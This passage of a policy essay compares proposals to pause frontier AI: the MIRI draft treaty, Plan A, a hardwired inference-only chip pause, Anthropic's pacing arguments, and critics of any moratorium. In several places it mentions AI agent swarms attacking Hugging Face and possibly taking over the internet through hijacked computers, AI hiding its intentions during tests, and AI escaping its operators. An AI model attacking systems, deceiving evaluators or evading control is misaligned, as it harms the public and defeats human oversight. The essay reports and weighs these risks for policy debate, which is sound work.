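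But Brookhart was discussing a pause in new models, and a halt lasting decades would be different. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that spending is based on the expectation that models will keep improving. Patients who might have benefited from better AI would lose too, and more so with every year of the halt.

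Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are sensible, but the proposal doesn't specify how to measure any of them. Because the council acts only by consensus, either founder could presumably keep the restrictions in force by disputing that the conditions had been met.

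A commentary from the National University of Singapore argues that a pause without exit criteria is only a deferral. It was criticizing a June 2026 report by Anthropic, but the criticism partly applies here. A deferral can still be worthwhile if researchers use the time well. The greater difficulty is that the halt may break down before they finish, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

### Plan A

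The AI Futures Project expects any halt to break down eventually. The scenario it announced in *AI 2040* is a recommendation told as a story, and the group does not present it as a forecast. Six people wrote it, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

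The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide that quotes the scenario at length, each declares its compute and the whole world briefly stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called Total Research Transparency, in which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the weights secret. This lets governments see what everyone is doing and agree to ban whatever alarms them. Development continues until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts and the main pause begins. The pause lasts until 2040, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*.

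Larsen and his co-authors considered an immediate and lasting stop, which they call Plan S. They think even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and they would rather restart development under good conditions than in the middle of a crisis. They also worry that a secret project could overtake everyone else during a complete stop. Their scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has some 200 million at the start of 2029. That project stays far behind as long as lawful development continues.

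Permitted development would also produce better AI systems to help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be unsafe to rely on. Larsen and his co-authors think the choice depends on much the same issue. They say people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to last and think more capable AI would add more danger than help.

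The main pause comes late, which is a serious weakness. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months. A secret project with little compute would take longer, but a five-year pause at the top-expert level would still leave much less room for error than a pause today.

Plan A also lets the number of chips grow, so a breakdown would leave both countries with far more computing power than they had at the start. The scenario's remedy is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, under which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, American and Canadian forces can quickly seize the Chinese sites, so China destroys its chips first. The United States destroys its chips in Mongolia for the same reason. The idea is ingenious, but each country has to put its most valuable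 machines within its rival's reach. Larsen concedes that the build-up makes sense only if covert projects are a serious concern and both the verification and the destruction are reliable.

Plan A gives up the least progress of the three designs. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the government pays citizens a dividend. Someone who supports a halt mainly to protect jobs would gain little from Plan A.

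Plan A does at least describe where it leads. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of its text, suggests in *Introducing Plan A* that when a politician proposes a data-centre ban, people should ask whether that politician has an equally good account of how things end. However, the plan's account generously assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of the country and the world, even though Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose the agreement.

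### The hardwired pause

A third proposal would change the chips themselves. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English.

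The plan relies on differences between inference and training. In inference, a chip passes data forward through the model, multiplying it by fixed weights. Training begins with the same forward pass, but the chip then compares the result with the desired answer, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. For a model with *N* weights, the forward pass takes roughly 2*N* operations per word or word fragment, and the backward pass takes about 4*N*. Training also requires chips to store many intermediate results and exchange corrections with thousands of other chips.

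Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. In one version, the manufacturer builds the weights of an approved model into the circuit, so nobody can change them. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one when a better model will appear within months, a drawback that a pause would remove.

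Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems, which is inference, and then adjusting the weights according to the results. Under a looser design, a cheat could use new chips for the attempts and a small hidden stock of old ones for the adjustments. Restricting the new chips to approved models would mostly prevent this, because the altered model would not run on them. But an approved model could still help people look for better algorithms.

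Until the old chips were gone, governments would have to find them and check that nobody was training on them. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, expects most to be traceable because companies record such expensive equipment for tax purposes. That is plausible for ordinary businesses, but a government hiding its own chips would have no tax reason to record them.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian's figure of 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra can be used to illustrate how much that rate matters. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3^10) in ten years. By arithmetic alone, two chips could then do the work of 100,000, and a run a hundred times larger than Astra's would take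 about 170. If the yearly factor were 1.5, that larger run would still take more than 170,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. Having fewer chips for experiments would presumably slow research, but nobody knows by how much. A ten-year pause may therefore need limits on research as well as on hardware.

The claim also depends on a nearly complete count of existing chips, strict monitoring of chip factories and patient governments. Eichengreen and his co-authors describe the pause as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of future cooperation. The prospect of that loss deters cheating only while detection is likely, and more efficient training would make detection less likely. They also acknowledge that companies whose models won approval could become protected monopolies unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.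 Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared projects at internationally governed sites.

In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that combines hardware limits with chip tracking. Their options include chips with a built-in ceiling on FLOP or restricted connections to other chips, alongside export controls, production quotas and licences. These measures would let governments limit training without replacing the world's stock of chips, but anyone who defeated the controls on a chip could use it for training again.

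### The three designs compared

| Design choice | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, and through them the rest of the world | The United States and China, preferably with others |
| What it stops | Training above set limits, and research towards superintelligence | Training briefly after the 2029 deal, then frontier development from 2035 to 2040 | Production of training-capable chips, and frontier training |
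| How others observe compliance | Inspectors at training sites, chip searches, interviews with researchers | Declared compute, audited clusters, published algorithms | A chip census, monitored factories, checks on old chips |
| How it treats non-members | Denies them AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Expects them to follow the two leaders | Could slow them by restricting chip supplies |
| What follows a breach | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of data centres if the deal collapses | Loss of future cooperation |
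| How it ends | When members agree that development is safe | With a planned restart in 2040 | After perhaps ten years |

The designs differ most in what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Under the MIRI draft, the existing chips would remain, and a country could return to large-scale training quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using AI. They note that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The hardwired pause would preserve inference but come closer to that delay, because a country that wanted to resume training would first have to make new chips. Plan A would leave the most computing power in place unless the mutual destruction worked.

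None of the designs offers a convincing way to force the United States or China to stop. The MIRI council acts by consensus, so it could hardly order measures against one of its two founders. The other founder could impose sanctions or resume its own development, but an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Fithian says other countries could slow a superpower that refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than reaching an agreement. He and his co-authors therefore study only the case in which both governments want to stop if each can verify that the other has stopped.

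Neither government wants that today. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan but could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. After such an attack, a government would want a halt within weeks, but the tools for checking chips are still in development and a census would take time. Working on both now would keep a halt possible, even for governments that have not decided whether they want one.

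## The case for slowing down only together while keeping a lead

Some people who build frontier AI also want a halt to be possible, but they don't want the United States to stop alone. They think a slowdown would make the world safer if all the leading developers joined it and could check on one another. A slowdown by one country could do harm, because a less careful developer elsewhere might take the lead. Until an agreement is possible, they want American companies to stay ahead and use the time their lead gives them to work on safety.

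### Three documents from inside the industry

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its version of this view in June 2026. *When AI builds itself* is mostly about how much AI already speeds up AI research. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic did not separate gains due to self-improvement from gains due to more computing power, more data and human-led research.

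Anthropic says it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. This would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. One company could pause immediately, but in Anthropic's view that would mainly change which company leads. Anthropic also says a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it does not propose any.

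The employees who signed the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warned that AI development could accelerate until people no longer understood or controlled the results. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the letter does not specify how to pace development. That omission probably made the letter easier to sign, so the signatures are good evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies but weak evidence of support for any particular method.

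Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had become convinced that the industry must slow down, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one in that attack, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He gives no probability for this forecast.

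Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law can forbid rivals to make such agreements.
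3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The third step has four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the levels in between as required testing before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

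Pacing differs from a moratorium in that training and technical progress would continue, Amodei says, with more time for companies to make their models safe and for evaluators to confirm it. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason is weaker if China stops too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Until he does, negotiators cannot count on his support for a verified halt, despite what Anthropic said in June.

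### A lead as time to spend

The central argument treats a lead as a limited amount of time. Suppose that American developers are *L* months ahead of their Chinese rivals and would reach a dangerous level of ability at time *T*, while the rivals would reach it at *T* + *L*. By slowing down alone, the Americans can delay the first arrival at that level by at most *L* months, because after that the rivals arrive first. They can stop for *L* months or work at half speed for 2*L* months, and either choice uses up the whole lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Amodei sets the same limit, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

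Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States leads China by six months. That lead would allow a six-month stop or a year at half speed. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If the lead is only six months, the United States cannot gain that much time by itself. It would have to enlarge its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

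Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares using them to study later dangers with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them how alignment fails. On this argument, a country that paused too early would use up its lead on less informative research and have none left when the dangerous systems were close.

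Amodei believes that the dangerous period has begun, so it is already time to slow down. This brings him closer to supporters of a national freeze than his language suggests. His second step would slow American companies before China agreed to anything, though only as much as their lead allowed.

The argument simplifies in two ways. A country may be able to use a lead more than once, since one with more computing power could pull ahead again after resuming. A lead is also hard to express in months. Bauschard points out that the United States might have the best model while China had AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The lead that matters for this argument is the time China needs to build an equally dangerous system, which a ranking of current models measures only roughly.

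A single company also cannot use the national lead to slow down alone. If Anthropic slowed down for six months, OpenAI or Google might pass it within weeks, and the most advanced American model would arrive almost as soon as before. For this reason, Amodei wants companies to agree on limits and now proposes a law. His outline includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

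### Enlarging the lead

In an earlier paper on the contest with China, Anthropic argued that democracies held a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are the main protection for that lead. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers can do fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Amodei also wants the government to act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres in other countries, theft of models and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

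Distillation lets a follower gain ability without repeating all the leader's work. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling Claude and GPT models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). KPBS adds that by some measures Chinese models are already as capable as American ones. If those measures are right, the United States has little lead to use up by slowing down, however many chips it has.

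Amodei expects his measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. If they cut China's rate of progress to four-fifths of America's, the lead would grow by 2.4 months a year. A six-month lead would then become about thirteen months after three years and eighteen after five, which would cover much of the extra time he wants. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how much the controls slow Chinese progress.

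However, if a dangerous swarm could appear within six to twelve months, the lead would have grown by only one to two and a half months by then. The New Indian Express column also objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the example, the lead would stop growing if American companies also slowed to four-fifths of their present pace. They could keep up that pace indefinitely without losing ground, which they could not do under a freeze. American companies can therefore use the months gained from export controls to slow down modestly or save them for later, but not both.

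The other task in the meantime is to build the tools for verification. Anthropic notes that the inspection systems behind earlier arms agreements, and the trust they needed, took decades to develop. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. This work would be useful even if the lead turned out to be small.

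Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that has begun, and Anthropic now works with some. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. The New Indian Express column contrasts them with bank examiners, who work for the supervisor, not the bank. Evaluators whom a company invites and can turn away are better than none, but a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on them.

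### What one company's restraint can show

A pause in releases can leave AI development running, because an unreleased model can still speed up its developer's research. Anthropic gave its staff access to its Mythos Preview model before releasing it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

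A pause in training by a single company would come closer to a national freeze, but the company's domestic competitors could continue and take its customers and staff. It may therefore lose more to them than it would under a law that stopped them too. Its experience would show which work it can stop, what it loses by stopping and what its safety researchers do with the time. But a voluntary pause could not test whether a government can enforce a ban on an unwilling company, because the company sets its own terms and can resume when it likes.

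We would also learn little about the foreign response from a pause by one American laboratory. Chinese developers have little reason to change course while several other American laboratories continue, and a pause of a few weeks would be too short to show how fast they catch up. A company can usefully practice the procedures for stopping, but the international risk that worries Amodei arises only when the whole American industry slows down.

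### Who gains from waiting

Those who hold this view profit from continuing to develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about and preparing to go public while telling investors about a market that could be worth $30 trillion. Fortune (2026) made a similar point about the timing of the June document. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted in Outlook Business, said that Anthropic wants people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". A company gives up nothing by offering to slow down on a condition that no one can yet meet. Chip controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

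Commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make it wrong. Amodei's support for export controls also predates the planned share sale. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he wrote that controls had become even more important, as ChinaTalk reported. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The best evidence of sincerity would be a commitment that requires sacrifice and that outsiders could enforce, such as a law with fixed limits.

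Without such a law, companies may never use their lead for safety work. At every stage, a company can justify continuing by saying that it should save its time for more dangerous systems ahead, or that its rival is now too close for it to slow down. Supporters could address this by naming in advance the ability at which companies must slow down, and by giving the decision to someone who does not profit from continuing. Measurement is an obstacle. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Even so, a rough trigger, such as a score on a set of tests, would be harder to postpone than a promise to act when the time is right.

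### Whether chip controls spoil the agreement

The plan depends on China's cooperation but includes measures to hold China back. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering" and "confrontation". In the state-run newspaper article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's help while restricting its development. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in making this argument, but the difficulty is real. Bauschard warns that a large American lead could prompt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

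A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, as the New Indian Express column describes it, offers some theoretical support. It models a two-player race whose results depend on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but a chip shortage does not have the same effect. The model is illustrative, comes partly from an organisation that campaigns for a halt, and is not evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

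Amodei replies that a wider lead would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. It might, if Chinese leaders concluded that they could not win and preferred a deal to falling further behind. They might equally put more money into making their own chips, which would weaken the controls and make the next agreement harder to check. Controls would work best as a bargaining tool if the United States offered to relax them in return for verified limits, but Amodei wants to keep them even while pursuing an agreement. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents with the controls still in place. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, because it doesn't require either country to give up any progress.

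## The case against any moratorium

The Trump administration accepted the hotline but opposes any halt to AI development. So do some people who take the dangers of AI much more seriously than it does. Their case combines three claims: that the losses from delay would be too great, that nobody could enforce a halt, and that an enforceable halt would itself be dangerous. A person can hold any of these without the others, and each needs a different answer.

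### What delay would cost

The objection about delayed benefits applies even if a halt works perfectly. Matthew Barnett, a researcher (not the Barnett at MIRI), argued in 2023 that AI could eventually make people richer by several orders of magnitude and bring forward cures for disease and ageing. Every year of delay would postpone those gains, and some people would die before the cures arrived.

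Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and a halt postpones this by *D* years. If only lives in the present population count, the halt is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of human extinction by more than 0.75 × *s* × *D* percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a twenty-year halt has to cut the risk by more than 1.5 points. If AI would prevent all of them, the halt has to cut the risk by more than 15 points, which is impossible if the whole risk is only 10%. Nobody knows the real value of *s*, and the calculation ignores wealth and disasters short of extinction.

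The answer changes if future generations count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a delay of more than ten million years might be justified if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, because so many people could live later. In Barnett's view, this argument rests on the weak assumptions that living people are replaceable, that distant welfare matters as much as present welfare, and that a civilisation would turn out just as well after a very long delay.

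The objection that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI counts more against a verified international halt than against a national freeze. If foreign developers kept working during a national freeze, the benefits would arrive later, but perhaps not much later.

### Whether a pause would backfire

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which Barnett and the other participants all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but disagreed about whether a pause would help. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

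One of Belrose's reasons for opposing a pause is that alignment researchers could test their ideas only on existing models while it lasted. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they test it, find faults and correct them. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks most of the theory they produced in those years has aged badly.

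She was also optimistic about the methods developers already had. Developers can read and change every weight in a model, which nobody can do with the connections in a brain, and training adjusts those weights directly towards the behaviour they want. She expected training to remove a hidden plan to harm people, because such a plan would not help the model score well. Critics replied that training corrects only behaviour that appears during training, and that a model could behave well there and differently elsewhere.

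The attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on Belrose's confidence that existing methods would keep working, but it also fits her view, which Amodei shares, that researchers need capable models to study. A halt begun now would leave researchers with systems much more informative than GPT-4, so it would probably set alignment research back less than a halt in 2023 would have.

Belrose also feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ended. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all the added computing power as soon as the government lifted the pause, and AI might then improve too fast for anyone to find and correct its faults. A gradual restart would reduce the danger, but she doubted that politicians would manage one.

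She assumed that a realistic pause would cover only some countries and not restrict hardware development. Later proposals vary on both points. The hardwired pause would end production of training-capable chips, which largely addresses her worry about a jump. The September bill from Sanders and Casar would pause training without limiting computing capacity, and Plan A would let the number of chips grow, so her objection applies to both.

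### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Barnett compares tax havens to countries that might break a moratorium on AI. Most governments would like a high minimum tax on capital, but any one of them can attract money by undercutting the rest, and repeated international efforts have failed to stop this. A country that built advanced AI while others waited could gain far more than a tax haven does. However, a country without advanced chips would need years to make them, while a parliament can cut a tax with one vote.

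Cheaper training would gradually remove that obstacle. Barnett suggests, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, that 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, at a 2023 price of roughly $1 million. He also cites estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years, and that better algorithms for computer vision halve the compute needed every nine months. If both trends held for a decade, the same result would cost around $6, about 165,000 times less (2^4 × 2^13.3).

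No government could police purchases of that size. But the calculation assumes that two past trends will continue, and a halt on chipmaking and research would slow both. Today's methods are also far less efficient than Barnett's estimate requires. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute, and it cannot do most human intellectual work. Barnett's figure happens to equal the ceiling in the MIRI draft. If he is right, someone could eventually train human-level AI without exceeding the ceiling, so the treaty would depend heavily on its research restrictions.

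Muhammad Amir, who studies security at Deakin University, doubts that governments would reach a treaty. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that states now associate AI with survival, and that each would have to slow down while suspecting that its rival had not. He cites the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of American controls meant to prevent it.

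That example shows how China responded to controls it had never accepted, so it is weaker evidence of how China would treat an agreement it had signed. Making phone chips is also a smaller task than equipping a frontier cluster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own AI hardware is probably still many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

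Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejects the idea that nobody can stop the AI race. He told the Security Council in September that the race is "the product of choices", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Governments could choose differently, which answers the claim that they will never agree to a moratorium, but they would still have to catch anyone who cheated.

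### If enforcement worked

Belrose thinks that a global halt is unlikely and that a successful one would do more harm than good, because its enforcers could become permanent tyrants. In Barnett's longer version of this argument, keeping AI from advancing for decades would probably require a world government, or something close to one, if training became cheap enough for small groups and better algorithms spread like any other idea. That government would have to monitor ordinary people and suppress what most countries regard as free speech.

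Barnett illustrates the danger with a device that Bostrom imagined, a tag around every citizen's neck that sends video and sound to monitoring stations. Barnett expects the damage to outlast the halt, noting that political attitudes in eastern Germany still differ from those in the west long after reunification. In the worst case, people would come to see a lack of progress as natural and never build advanced AI.

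He also doubted that a temporary halt would stay temporary. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI halt might last even longer if developers had to prove their systems safe, because an AI could hide its intentions during tests. The growing danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the halt ended would give governments another reason to keep extending it.

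Some moratoria do end, as the American pause on funding for gain-of-function research did after about three years. Barnett's worry applies most to designs that set conditions for ending the halt instead of an end date, such as the MIRI draft and the data-centre bill. It applies less to Finke's five-year term, though members could still extend the halt.

Readers replied in 2023 that governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies, so nobody should treat such rule as far-fetched. He conceded that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was. He was much less certain about a brief pause. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how close the danger is and how long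 a halt would have to last.

Under the 2025 and 2026 designs, inspectors would mostly watch chips, factories and data centres, and the designs would not begin with anything like Bostrom's tags. But they create powers that a government could abuse, especially the MIRI draft, which would monitor researchers. The table lists some of these powers alongside limits that would make abuse harder.

| Power | Possible abuse | Limit that would help |
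|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips and data centres | Stealing secrets or spying on users | Inspectors take no data away, as in the MIRI draft, and use what they learn only to judge compliance |
| Restricting and monitoring research | Silencing scientists or political critics | A short public list of forbidden work, with appeals to an independent court |
| Approving training runs | Blocking competitors while favouring state projects | Identical rules for governments and companies, with published reasons |
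| Denying chips to outsiders and disrupting their projects | Two powers dominating everyone else | Votes for smaller members and independent findings before any penalty |
| Extending the halt | Keeping restrictions after the danger has passed | A fixed term that lapses unless members renew it |

The council in the MIRI draft would be a poor start for a world government, because it could not overrule the United States or China. Smaller countries have more to fear from it, because those two governments would decide who could own AI chips and might find that arrangement too profitable to give up.

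These limits would also weaken enforcement. Appeals take time, and a fixed term lets cheaters prepare for its expiry. These weaknesses would probably be tolerable in a five-year halt verified mainly through hardware checks. A halt lasting decades would require monitoring more people as training became cheaper, and no legal safeguards fully answer Barnett's objection to that monitoring.

Power may also concentrate if development continues. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described a transfer of power from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A government that controlled superintelligence would have better surveillance tools than any treaty inspectorate. Anyone worried about tyranny therefore has to compare the danger of enforcing a moratorium with the danger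 of continued development, which a halt would reduce if it bound governments' own AI projects.

### The Trump administration's position

President Trump opposes a halt mainly because he wants economic growth and a lead over China. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He dismissed warnings about AI by comparing them to warnings about climate change, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He added that the American government would watch AI through the Department of Justice, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

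Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public statements fit poorly with the claim that China agreed, because that summer he had called for more laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control.

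Trump's position changed somewhat in November. On the 19th he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). On the 20th, after talks with Xi, he announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails and had not discussed definitions (HuffPost Greece, *Τραμπ*).

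Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Accepting any joint limit is a real change for Trump, but neither announcement would slow AI development. His dislike of global regulation does not rule out a verified halt, which could begin as an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, but his refusal to "stifle growth" is the bigger obstacle.

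### What the critics would do instead

Amir would control the most dangerous uses of AI by requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force and by setting up direct lines through which rival powers can calm a crisis. He calls both measures self-enforcing because each side benefits from observing them whatever its rival does. This is plausible for the direct lines but less so for human authorisation, since a commander who expects the other side to have faster machines has a reason to remove the human. The authorisation rule could also be harder for outsiders to check than the number of chips, because the same drone can operate with or without a person's approval.

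In November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI. Its founding memorandum focuses on fraud and other misuse, including by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can pursue such crimes without an international inspection body, though they often need foreign governments to hand over suspects and evidence. But prosecution does little about the loss of control that most supporters of a halt fear, because an AI system that escapes its operators may have no criminal user to prosecute.

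Testing models before release would address more of that danger. Barnett was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful models and compulsory liability insurance for their developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. In September the administration secured a voluntary version from leading companies. They have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

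A country can test its own companies' models without foreign inspectors, but it cannot test models that foreign companies keep private and can do little about those they release for anyone to download. Amir reports that when the American government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June, the company noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Tests before release also come too late to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Governments that wanted assurance about each other's unreleased models would need much of the access that a verified halt requires.

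Other critics would argue from national power. Free Beacon argues that a country already under cyberattack should not give up better defences. It adds that Chinese hackers have used a freely available model to break into Taiwanese government websites. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone. Under a verified halt, however, both sides would keep the tools they have and neither could legally build better ones, although criminals could still misuse existing models.

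Trump's policy is similar. He wants more data centres in the United States, would penalise American companies that build them abroad, and says China should get only older chips. This requires no agreement with Beijing, but the United States can deter a Chinese project only if it finds out in time and can credibly threaten to respond. Without inspectors, it would depend on its spies, whose mistakes could lead to a needless confrontation. A threat of retaliation also can't deter an AI system that has escaped the government that built it.

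## How long a lone freeze and a mutual halt can last

A country that stops AI development alone keeps its lead only until a rival catches up. A halt by two countries depends on each being able to detect a secret restart by the other and respond before the cheating country gains a decisive lead. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both cases in *Agreements Have a Clock*. His parameters are illustrative, and he assumed what each outcome would be worth to each government, so his figures are better for showing what the length of a halt depends on than for predicting how long one would last.

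### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of ability. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

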